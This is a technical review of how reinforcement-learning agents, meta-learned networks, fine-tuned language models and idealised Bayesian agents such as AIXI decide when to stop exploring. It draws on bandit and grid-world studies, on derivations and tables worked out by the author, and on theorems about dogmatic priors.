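A direct test of stopping would count how often the trained agent pulled an arm for information and record when it last did so. Mikulik and colleagues compared total reward, because a bandit can have several equally good policies that choose different arms. Total reward is a fairly rough measure of probing. If two arms pay out 55% and 50% of the time, an agent that alternated between them for all 20 pulls would lose only 0.5 out of a possible 11 on average. In the bandit where each arm's payout probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average gap between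 the arms is a third, so ten needless pulls of the worse arm would lose more than 3 on average. The results therefore rule out constant over-exploration, but the trained agents could have probed too much or too little when the arms had similar payout probabilities.

The ideal player also solved a slightly different problem from the trained agents. Gittins indices are exactly right for an endless lifetime with a constant discount factor, but these episodes ended after 20 pulls. Mikulik and colleagues define the optimal policy with nothing to gain after the last pull, then substitute Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95 and describe no correction for the ending. The two settings roughly match, since a discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps. But an endless lifetime with that discount factor has 36% of its weight after the twentieth pull, when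 these episodes are already over.

The difference is largest at the end of the episode. If every payout chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an untried arm has an expected payout of 0.5 and, at this discount factor, a Gittins index of about 0.76. An agent with one pull left should value that arm at 0.5, because it can't use what it learns. The index player values it at 0.76 whether it has one pull left or twenty, so it can still explore on the last pull. The trained agents earned almost the same as this player. Either they had not learned to respond to the end of the episode, or responding to it earned too little extra reward to notice. A two-armed bandit with payouts of 0 or 1 and 20 pulls has only about 10,600 possible combinations of successes and failures, so an exact comparison with the optimal policy was feasible for two of the four bandits.

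Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training reaches it. When they trained networks that could see only a short window of recent steps, which breaks the first condition, performance dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit is still a clearer demonstration of stopping than any of these four, because its probes can be counted.

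### A search that ends at the goal

In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) built an agent whose uncertainty can be observed directly. One part of the network turns the agent's experience into an approximate posterior over tasks, represented by a few averages and variances. A second part, the decoder, learns to predict past and future observations and rewards from that posterior, so the posterior has to contain what distinguishes one task from another. The policy takes the agent's position and the posterior as input and learns from reward alone, with no bonus for reducing uncertainty. Without the decoder and its prediction objective, the design reduces to RL², the recurrent agent from the earlier maze experiments.

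The test was a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent started at the bottom left, and the goal could be anywhere except near the start. At each step, the agent could move in one of four directions or stay where it was. It received a reward of 1 for every step on the goal square and a penalty of 0.1 for every step elsewhere. After 15 steps, the agent was reset to the start, with its memory intact and the goal in the same place.

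In an example run that Zintgraf and colleagues picked and call representative, the agent searches the grid systematically. The decoder's predictions fall to zero for each square the agent has visited, and it moves on to squares that could still hold the goal. When it reaches the goal, the variances in its posterior drop close to zero and the search ends. From then on, the best strategy is to stay on the goal and return to it after each reset. Zintgraf and colleagues also measured average reward over 20 training runs. A Bayes-optimal agent does as well from its second episode as an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD reached that level by its third episode, while posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling that guesses a goal, walks to it and then guesses again, needed six.

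This is the clearest case so far of an agent that stops because it has resolved its uncertainty, since its search ends when its belief collapses. The reward makes stopping easy to learn, though, because the goal never moves and each step away from it loses 1.1 in reward. A grid where the agent could find one goal without knowing whether a better one existed would be a harder test, and agents trained with RL² have stopped searching too soon in such environments.

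Zintgraf and colleagues also tried simulated robots that had to work out, for example, whether to run forwards or backwards. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while the three other methods needed more than one. With only two possible directions, an agent can identify the right one from the first few rewards, so these results provide little evidence about when an agent stops a long search.

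### Taking away the reasons to explore

Many methods give agents an exploration bonus or make them sometimes act at random. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether agents would explore without such help. They call their objective greedy because it contains only task reward, though it includes reward from later episodes, with a discount factor of 0.9 per episode. They proposed that exploration should emerge under three conditions: the task repeats, so that what the agent learns stays useful; the agent remembers earlier episodes; and training gives credit for rewards that arrive in later episodes.

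They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The environments were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that gives a larger reward the sooner the agent reaches it. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/*n*, so each task lasted *n* episodes on average. They varied *n* and the number of tokens of history the model could see. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the task.

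| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Task lasts 30 episodes on average, 1,024 tokens of memory | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Task lasts 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Task lasts 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Task lasts 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not reported |

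With the full settings, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling (0.61) and a method that usually takes the arm with the best rewards so far and sometimes picks at random (0.50). Shortening the task or the memory enough removed this advantage. Frozen Lake needed more memory than the bandit because its episodes are longer and take up more tokens.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes without repetition or memory. Their evidence is mainly the fall in reward, which is ambiguous. When every episode brings a new task, information has no later use, so an agent that probed constantly would score about as badly as one that never probed. The same is true of an agent that probes but forgets what it finds. The results show that exploration no longer improves reward under those conditions, but one would have to count the agents' actions to tell whether they also stopped exploring.

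Rentschler and Roberts recorded actions in two places. In one Frozen Lake grid, over ten trials, the agents spent about 9% of their steps in holes during the first three episodes, 2% during episodes 4 to 7 and 0.2% from episode 8 onwards. Their visits also became concentrated on the paths to the nearest goal. Uninformed behaviour therefore declined measurably within a single task, but the pattern was untidy. Even in the late episodes, the agents spent almost three-quarters of their steps on the start square and the one below it, and Rentschler and Roberts attribute much of this sort of waste to walking into walls. Some agents never found the goal, while others found it early by luck and stopped exploring.

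In the third condition, training gave no credit for later episodes, but the bandit agent surprisingly did about as well as before. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 but stayed well above random. The bandit agent in this condition learns only to estimate the reward from its next pull, so its objective does not reward gathering information. Yet its choices varied widely across repeated trials of the same task at first and became more uniform with experience. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the model's estimates fluctuate with the details of the history, but less so as evidence accumulates, so that always taking the highest estimate amounts to a rough form of Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that they have not established this theoretically.

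If they are right, two agents can show the same decline in exploration for different reasons, so we can't identify the kind of agent from the decline alone. An agent that weighs later reward stops when probing would lose more reward than the information is expected to add. A Thompson sampler stops as its belief narrows, however much time is left. With one pull left and a 5% chance that the other arm is better, it would still try the other arm one time in twenty. It would also never pull an arm that could not be the best one, such as the eleventh arm, even to gain information.

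The training data made learning easier too. Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent on records of uniformly random play, so it never had to find useful probes on its own. They also filled its memory with random play before each test.

### Transformers that decide when to answer

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies a task in which stopping is an explicit choice. A hidden target takes one of several values. At each step the agent either calls a tool that returns a noisy clue or gives its answer, which ends the episode. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks with the total cost of the calls made, and a wrong one earns nothing. The prior, the reliability and cost of each tool, and the budget vary from episode to episode, so no fixed sequence of actions works across episodes. The optimal policy, which determines whether to call a tool or answer after any history,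 can be computed exactly.

Their measure avoids the main weakness of comparing rewards. They searched for histories on which several candidate rules disagree, fixed that set before looking at the trained models, and measured how far each model's action probabilities were from each rule's. The candidates included the optimal policy and the knowledge gradient, which values a tool call only by how much it would improve an immediate answer.

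A simple case shows how these differ. Suppose there are two equally likely targets, each call is right 80% of the time and multiplies the eventual reward by 0.95, and calls are unlimited. After one call the agent is 80% sure, so answering earns 0.80 on average. Calling once more and then answering earns 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so an agent following the knowledge gradient answers. But an agent that keeps calling until one target leads by two clues earns about 0.85. Judging each probe by its immediate benefit makes the agent stop too soon, for the same reason that it undervalued single noisy probes in the previous section.

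Wu and colleagues found that small transformers trained only on the final outcome came closest to the optimal policy, while those trained on a score for the progress made at each step came closest to the knowledge gradient. They then varied how much credit an action received for later progress, from none (0) to full (1). As the credit increased, the models' choices moved from the knowledge gradient towards the optimal policy, and became closer to the optimal policy between 0.5 and 0.7. Somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the training score stopped favouring any suboptimal action on the test histories, and the models' behaviour hardly changed beyond that point. An agent's stopping rule therefore depends on what its designers reward, even with the same tasks and network.

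The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that received the tool descriptions in ordinary English. The contrast persisted when Wu and colleagues reworded the descriptions. The model's reward collapsed when they shuffled the descriptions among the tools, so the model was using their content. But the model received the exact reliability of every tool and chose from a fixed list of actions. Finding the closest match among a few candidate rules does not show what the network computes internally.

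*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a transformer that learns both what to probe and when to stop, for problems where the only aim is to identify the correct hypothesis. The designers give the agent a stop action and set the confidence it must learn to reach, much as a user of Wald's sequential test sets an error rate. The agents in the grids and bandits had no preset confidence level, so the rewards determined how certain they had to be before stopping.

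### Beyond problems with a known answer

In all the strongest results, researchers could compute the ideal stopping point and compare the agent with it. Hoppmann and Scholz describe VariBAD as almost Bayes-optimal but note that nobody has demonstrated or proven that it remains so on more sophisticated task distributions. For larger agents, stopping is inferred from the fact that their objective rewards it and that small agents learned it under the same kind of objective. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on training coming close to the best policy and on later tasks resembling the training tasks. When the tasks differ, Zintgraf and colleagues expected the agent to update its belief wrongly and its policy to be unable to respond properly to the unfamiliar belief.

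Large language models are a harder case because they were not trained on a series of separate tasks drawn from a known distribution. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory can start to meta-learn from a single long stream of data, even if no one designed it to. The network returns to the same memory state many times, and each stretch between visits acts as a separate training task. Designers then have little control over what the network learns, and no one can write down the prior that its stopping rule is adapted to.

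An agent's beliefs may also be inaccurate. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), large foundation models are often poorly calibrated to the true Bayesian posterior, so their stated probabilities differ from those an ideal learner would hold on the same evidence. Such a model could stop at the wrong time even if it weighed the value of a probe perfectly. If it is 99% sure when the evidence supports only 80%, it will stop too early, and if it is underconfident, it will keep looking for something it has already found.

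## How the time remaining sets the amount of exploration

An agent that is 95% sure of its task should probe with 100 turns left but not with 10. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same rule for agents trained on many tasks, that more exploration is optimal when more time is left. Lange and Sprekeler tested whether networks learn this rule from training in *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), and looked for conditions in which it is best not to explore.

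Lange and Sprekeler took their question from biology, where researchers have long argued over which behaviours animals inherit and which they learn. Inheriting a behaviour makes sense when it suits every environment the animal might be born into. Lange and Sprekeler argue that it can also make sense when adapting would help a great deal but would take so long that the animal would have too little life left to benefit.

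### A safe arm and a risky arm

Their simplest test is a bandit with two arms and a lifetime of *T* pulls. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm has an average payout μ, which stays fixed within a lifetime. Each lifetime's μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, and individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. A large σ_p means μ varies widely between lifetimes, so the risky arm is often better than the safe one. A large σ_l means each payout gives little information about μ.

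On average the risky arm loses 1 per pull, so at the start the only reason to pull it is to find out whether this is one of the good ones. Suppose the agent pulls it *n* times, then chooses whichever arm looks better and keeps it for the other *T* − *n* pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^{*}=\arg\max_{n}\Big\{-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\cdot\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu>0)\big]\Big\}$$

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after the *n* pulls, and the term **1**(μ̂ > 0) equals 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. Exploration loses 1 per pull on average. Afterwards the agent earns μ per pull if it keeps the risky arm, and nothing if it switches to the safe one.

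To evaluate the formula we need to know how much μ̂ varies from one lifetime to another. With no pulls it is always −1. After *n* pulls it follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance

$$s^2=\frac{n\,\sigma_p^4}{\sigma_l^2+n\,\sigma_p^2}$$

which rises from 0 towards σ_p² as *n* grows. (Lange and Sprekeler's appendix has 1/(1/σ_p² + *n*/σ_l²) in its place. That is the agent's remaining uncertainty about μ, which shrinks as *n* grows.) The expected total reward is then

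$$-n+(T-n)\left[s\,\varphi(1/s)-\Phi(-1/s)\right]$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

The table shows the results of maximising this expression for σ_p = σ_l = 2. With these values, the risky arm is better in 31% of lifetimes. The numbers were calculated for this report and are not from the paper.

| Lifetime (*T*) | Best number of exploratory pulls (*n*\*) | Share of lifetime | Expected total reward | Expected total if the agent knew μ from the start |
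|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 26.9 | 39.6 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 353 | 396 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 0.5% | 3,817 | 3,956 |

As with the noisy probes, the agent explores more in total when its life is longer but spends a smaller share of that life exploring. It also earns a larger share of what a perfectly informed agent would earn, from a fifth with 10 pulls to 96% with 10,000.

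Now suppose σ_p is only 0.5, with σ_l still 2. The risky arm is better in 2.3% of lifetimes, and usually by a small margin. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, knowing μ from the start would add only 0.42 to the expected total payout. That is less than the average loss from a single exploratory pull, so *n*\* is 0. In a lifetime of 1,000 pulls it would add 4.2, so at most four exploratory pulls could be worthwhile. But the payouts are so noisy that the estimate of μ after four pulls is positive only about 4 times in a million, so *n*\* is 0 there too.

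The optimal number of exploratory pulls stays at 0 until the lifetime reaches about 31,000 pulls, then jumps to nearly 50. A short block of exploration almost never produces enough evidence to change the agent's choice, so the agent should either explore a lot or not at all. This explains why Lange and Sprekeler found a hard threshold between learning and not learning, which moves as the lifetime grows.

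### Fixed blocks and adaptive rules

Under the formula, the agent decides how long to explore before it sees any payouts. Lange and Sprekeler defend this by noting that their trained agents' choices quickly became predictable after an initial phase of exploration. An ideal learner would do better by reacting to each payout. With σ_p = σ_l = 2 and 1,000 pulls, the best fixed block is 15 pulls. But if the first payout is −6, the agent's estimate of μ falls from −1 to −3.5. Learning μ exactly would then be worth about 3.1 over the remaining pulls, while the next pull of the risky arm would lose 3.5 on average. The agent should therefore abandon that arm immediately. As in the earlier bandit with a known arm, it then has no reason to go back.

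*n*\* is therefore the best length for a fixed block, and is less informative about the Bayes-optimal agent. It also exaggerates how quickly exploration needs to grow with the lifetime. After *n* pulls, the agent's expected shortfall on each later pull is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. One more exploratory pull reduces the total later shortfall by an amount proportional to *T*/*n*², while the loss from making that pull hardly changes with *n*, so the best *n* grows with the square root of *T*. In the table, it roughly triples each time the lifetime increases tenfold. For a lifetime of a million pulls, it would be about 500.

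The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that adaptive rules need far less. Suppose two arms have unknown averages that differ by Δ, and payouts vary around each average with standard deviation 1. For any strategy that does reasonably well whatever the averages are, the regret in a long lifetime is at least about

$$R_T\approx\frac{2\log T}{\Delta}$$

*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a short proof. An agent that rarely pulls the worse arm can hardly tell its situation from one in which that arm is slightly better than the other. In that situation, abandoning the arm would lose reward on almost all *T* pulls, so the agent's chance of wrongly abandoning it has to fall to around 1/*T*, as with the noisy probes. This takes about log *T* units of evidence, measured in log odds. Each pull of the worse arm supplies Δ²/2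 units on average, so the agent needs about 2 log *T*/Δ² pulls of it and loses Δ on each.

For Δ = 1 this gives about 14 pulls in a lifetime of 1,000 and 28 in a lifetime of a million. The fixed block grew from 15 to about 500 over the same range. We can compare only the growth rates, because the fixed block is a compromise over every value of μ, while the bound applies separately to each gap. The fixed block does badly because of this compromise. It has to be long enough for arms that are hard to tell apart, so the agent spends just as long on arms that are obviously much worse.

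Garivier and colleagues calculated how much an agent that knows *T* gains from flexibility. They compare the agent to a company testing two versions of a website. The company can show both versions equally for a fixed period and then pick one, alternate until the evidence is strong enough and then pick one, or remain free to switch at any time. The table gives the lowest achievable regret over a long lifetime for each option, as a multiple of log *T*/Δ.

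| Strategy | Agent knows the size of the gap Δ | Agent doesn't know Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of pulls, then commit | 4 | no workable choice |
| Alternate until the evidence suffices, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Free to switch at any time | 1/2 | 2 |

Permanently committing to one arm doubles the regret, even with a well-chosen stopping point, because the agent can't switch back if that arm starts to look worse. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) examines whether strategies with more than two stages can recover this loss. The best strategies explore less and less over time, with no clear final step. Whether this matters in practice depends on the lifetime. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, one of the strategies that commit did very well over short lifetimes, and the others started to overtake it only when *T*Δ² was much larger than 10, meaning well over 250 pulls.

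Lai and Robbins's bound applies to agents that have no prior and must do well whatever the arms' average rewards are. An agent with a prior can permanently stop trying an arm and accept the risk of being wrong, like the discounted bandit player described earlier.

### Networks that learn not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL²-type recurrent networks on this bandit, with many combinations of σ_p, σ_l and lifetime. The networks received a time signal in addition to the usual inputs. Lange and Sprekeler then tested them on bandits where the risky arm's average was always −1, making it the worse arm, and counted each pull of it as exploration.

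The networks reproduced both regimes, with some exploring before settling on an arm and others always choosing the safe arm. The boundary between the regimes moved with the lifetime as the theory predicted, so longer lifetimes made exploration worthwhile for noisier arms. Because of the variance formula in the appendix, I think this is good evidence for the two regimes and the moving boundary, but weaker evidence that the networks made exactly the right number of pulls.

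The two kinds of network also had different hidden states. In a network trained where exploration is worthwhile, the hidden state settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. In a network trained where exploration isn't worthwhile, the hidden state seemed to settle into a single pattern, and the network chose the safe arm even in lifetimes where the risky one was better. Its behavior resembles that of an agent that has finished exploring, although it never learned anything about the task it was in.

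Near the boundary, training gave inconsistent results. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with a lifetime of 100 on the same task distribution, just inside the region where exploring is optimal, changing only the random starting weights. Many never pulled the risky arm, and the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

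The fixed-block formula suggests why. With a lifetime of 100, σ_p = 1 and σ_l = 1.5, blocks of different lengths give the following expected totals (again newly calculated).

| Exploratory pulls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | 0 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

Three pulls are best, but one pull is worse than none. If a network has learned never to explore, a small change towards exploring lowers its reward, so training reverses the change. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem in which learning to explore and learning to exploit depend on each other. This problem may also have affected the agents in the maze of treasures and traps.

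Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the best learner. Here the networks that got stuck lost almost no reward, since the best block earns only 0.18 more over 100 pulls than never exploring. Yet two agents with the same design, tasks and lifetime can differ in whether they seek information at all, so we shouldn't draw conclusions about a training method from a single trained agent.

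### A maze with three goals

Bandits leave out most of what makes exploration hard, such as having to travel to get information. Lange and Sprekeler therefore built a 6-by-6 grid with three hidden goals. The least valuable goal is in the same place in every task. The medium one can be in any of five places, and the most valuable in any of eleven places along the far edges. When the agent reaches a goal, it collects the reward and returns to the bottom left corner. The goals stay where they are for the rest of the agent's life, so it can search on a few trips and collect rewards on the others.

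Agents trained with short lifetimes walked back and forth to the small, certain goal. With longer lifetimes, agents searched the places where the medium goal might be, and with the longest, they searched for the most valuable one. The agents also searched more of the grid and learned to avoid the less valuable goals, which would have sent them back to the start.

The agent stopped searching once it found the most valuable goal. From then on it took the same route every time, shorter than the one it had followed while searching. When too little time remained to reach that goal again, it went to the small goal nearby instead. This is better evidence than the bandit results that an agent responds to the time remaining, because the agent knew where the best goal was and still changed its behaviour as the end approached.

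### A stopping point learned for a different lifetime

Lange and Sprekeler then tested agents on lifetimes longer or shorter than the one they had trained on. Average reward per step fell as the difference grew, in both directions. Agents trained on a fixed lifetime had learned a strategy for that lifetime and couldn't adjust it well to another.

In the bandit with σ_p = σ_l = 2, an agent can lose reward if it learns the best fixed block for its training lifetime and then uses the same block whatever its real lifetime.

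| Trained for | Exploratory pulls | Reward in a lifetime of 10 | Reward in a lifetime of 100 | Reward in a lifetime of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 198 |
| 100 | 4 | −2.1 | 26.9 | 317 |
| 1,000 | 15 | −10 | 16.7 | 353 |

The agent trained for 10 pulls earns only 56% of the achievable reward in a lifetime of 1,000 pulls, because a single payout often leads it to the wrong arm. The agent trained for 1,000 pulls spends all of a 10-pull lifetime exploring and loses 10 on average. A real network could react to payouts and would probably do better, but it would face the same problem.

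An agent may stop exploring because it worked out that further probes weren't worth making, or because it had usually stopped at that point in training. We can't tell which from one lifetime, so we would have to change the time available and see whether the stopping point moves. The same test could also be run on the bandit agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained without credit for later rewards. If its exploration declines only because evidence accumulates, as they suspect, giving it ten times as long should leave its early choices unchanged.

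Lange and Sprekeler give the example of a robot controller trained in simulation that must adapt quickly on a real machine, where long experimentation could cause damage. Designers might train it with a short lifetime to limit this risk, but that biases it towards fixed habits, and it may explore too little to find the best solution. An observer could easily mistake its limited exploration for a sign that it had learned all it needed to.

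### Telling the agent how long it has

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent how much time it has. Lange and Sprekeler's networks received a time signal, but by default it was scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A signal that always runs from −1 at birth to 1 at death gives the agent the fraction of its life that has passed, but not the length of that life. An agent halfway through its life could have 5 steps left or 500, and it should explore differently in each case.

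Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned an update rule, itself a neural network, that trains other agents from scratch. The rule received the fraction of training completed, *n*/*N*, and the logarithm of the total training length, *N*. They trained it on small grid worlds with varying amounts of training time.

In held-out environments, agents trained with this rule finished with a higher return than agents trained with the original version at every training length tested. In one task with rare rewards, they reached the maximum return in an eighth of the time. Their actions stayed random for longer when training was longer, while the original rule followed the same exploration schedule regardless of training length. Longer runs generally performed worse than shorter runs at the same step but finished with a higher return.

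Information about time was not enough by itself; the rule also had to be trained on its long-term effects. Jackson and colleagues also trained the time-aware rule with the more common method of meta-gradients, which works backwards through the agent's updates to find how the rule should change. Memory limits restrict this method to a short stretch of the agent's training. The resulting rule received the same two time inputs but did not consistently adapt to the total length, and its return was lower at all lengths. The successful version used evolution strategies, which try many small variations of the rule and keep the changes that improve the agent's return at the end of its whole training.

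This is limited evidence about self-limiting exploration for two reasons. Jackson and colleagues scored only the final return, not the reward lost along the way, so their rule was penalized less for exploring longer than a bandit player would be. They also measured exploration by the randomness of the agent's actions, and random actions don't necessarily gather useful information.

Another remedy is to vary the lifetime during training, and researchers have tried this on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Each task has rules about what happens when objects touch, and the agent finds the hidden ones by trying combinations. During training, AdA got between one and six attempts at each task, and its inputs included information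 about the attempt and the time.

With one or two attempts, AdA tried out combinations of objects until it found a solution or reached a dead end. With more attempts, it repeated the solution it had found more efficiently. On a task where the wrong pair of objects disappears, eight attempts brought it close to the score of an agent trained specially on the test tasks. With only one attempt, AdA did as well as an agent trained with only one attempt. Training for longer lifetimes therefore had not made it perform worse in a short one, as we would expect if it followed a single fixed schedule.

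AdA's performance kept improving up to 13 attempts, about twice as many as it had seen in training, and then levelled off. Bauer and colleagues found that raising the maximum number of training attempts to 24 greatly improved performance in later attempts, even with the same memory. Lengthening the memory alone didn't help, but doing both worked best, and the agent then kept adapting for more than 30 minutes of simulated time. The original agent had stopped improving at 13 attempts partly because training had never rewarded improvement over that many attempts.

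They measured the score on the last attempt and did not count probes. An agent can stop improving because it has stopped exploring, forgets what it finds, or explores without using the results. Some agents have the opposite problem and keep searching in long tasks. *METTA* reports that TrMRL, an earlier transformer agent, was hard to scale to long horizons and tended to repeat similar exploration.

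Memory also limits language models trained in this way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained Qwen-3 models over repeated attempts at the same task, using only five training environments. The whole history had to fit in a context window of 32,000 tokens, which kept the lifetimes fairly short. If the lesson from the mazes carries over, such a model stops exploring at a point suited to tasks that end within one context window, and we have little basis for predicting when it would stop in a task that lasts for days.

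## Whether wide or renewed uncertainty keeps exploration going

The trained agents described so far faced short lists of possibilities, such as which arm gives the most reward or which square contains the goal. An agent in the wider world would face far more possibilities, and the world could change after the agent learned about it. Either could plausibly keep an agent exploring forever. Theorists have studied the extreme case of breadth, in which agents consider every world a computer could simulate.

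### An agent that considers every computable world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal learner. It is a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate, including those with traps and those whose rules change after a million steps. Each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves its weight in the prior, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but if wide uncertainty alone could keep an ideal learner exploring, it should keep AIXI exploring.

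Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually do as well, on average over time, as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*). Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

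Leike (2016) proves Orseau's theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. For any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments, there is an environment in which, from some step onwards, the agent's value is exactly 1/2 below the best it could achieve. A policy's value here is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that earning the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

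The proof uses an environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other starts a detour that gives no reward and lasts for almost the agent's whole effective horizon. If the agent took the detour infinitely many times, its discounted future reward at the start of each detour would be almost zero. A Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately, so it would also come to expect almost zero. But the agent always gives the true environment at least its original probability *w*, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there, so it can always expect at least *w*/2 by choosing the safe action. This is a contradiction, so the agent must eventually stop taking the detour.

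A second environment could be identical until the agent has given up on detours, after which the detour leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it keeps collecting 1/2 when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent still considers the second environment possible, but it has concluded that checking again would lose more reward than it could expect to gain.

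The theorem shows that such environments exist, but it gives no general time by which AIXI stops exploring. In other environments, AIXI might explore for much longer.

### One more try

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simpler example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the world where action 1 never gives a reward, and probability 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each world where its rewards start at step *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

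Always choosing action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 0 instead. With probability 1/4 it has started paying, and the agent stays with it for a value of 1. Otherwise, the agent earns nothing on that step and returns to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On average, the try is worth

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.45=0.5875,$$

so the ideal agent should explore early on.

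Suppose instead that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every world in which action 1 began paying by then. The probability that it never pays rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Even if every remaining world paid the maximum immediately, another try would be worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455.$$

That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. It still considers infinitely many worlds in which action 1 will pay.

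Cohen and colleagues chose step 100 to leave a comfortable margin. The same bound is already about 0.496 after a failure at step 9, so that one failure is enough to end exploration. The agent's prior gives probability 1/22 to worlds where action 1 begins giving reward after step 9. If the agent is in one of those worlds and tries action 1 at step 9, it will earn 1/2 for ever when it could have earned 1.

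The cut-off depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor γ, no further try is worth making after a failure at about step 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. This is around step 100 for γ = 0.99 and step 1,000 for γ = 0.999. When the agent stops depends on the probability that one more try will succeed, not on the length of its list of possible worlds, which is infinite in every case.

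This probability can stay high after a success. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) illustrates this with simplified AIXI agents searching a 10-by-10 grid in which only one tile dispensed rewards. One agent's prior allowed for only one dispenser, so it had nothing left to look for after finding that one. Another agent modelled every tile separately and gave each one a high probability of being a dispenser. Finding one dispenser gave it no information about the other tiles, so it kept exploring and earned less on average. Its exploration was sensible given its mistaken beliefs about the grid.

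### Priors that prevent exploration

A prior can also discourage exploration completely. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, however poor. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. It gives a little weight, set by a small number ε, to the ordinary mixture of all computable environments.

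An agent with this prior follows the chosen policy as long as it expects a value above ε from it. With ε = 0.01, leaving the policy is worth at most 0.0099, because the agent thinks doing so carries a 99% chance of never earning anything again. It therefore never leaves, and its experience is the same whether or not the threat is real, so even after a million steps the evidence has not changed the relative weights of the two possibilities.

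In a bandit problem, such an agent can stay forever on any arm whose average reward is above zero. If its task is to predict a sequence of bits and the chosen policy gets one bit in three right, the agent does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter note, however, that an agent that cares only about its next reward predicts well in this task, because it ignores the threat to its later rewards.

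These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter think we should consider them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior over all computable environments. AIXI's weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language, and a contrived enough language turns an ordinary prior into a dogmatic one. An agent with such a prior can appear to have finished learning when it never started, like Lange and Sprekeler's networks that always chose the safe arm.

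An important exception is that a Bayes-optimal agent's value approaches the best possible if its effective horizon grows without limit and the environment is ergodic, with finitely many states that the agent can observe. In an ergodic environment, the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike explains that exploring such an environment to any given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps become a vanishing share of the future that the agent cares about, so exploring again barely reduces its value. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent.

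Ordinary discounting keeps the effective horizon constant, but weighting step *t* by 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) makes it grow. At step 100, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 100 steps, and at step 10,000, half falls on the next 10,000. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to how people generally become less short-sighted as they age.

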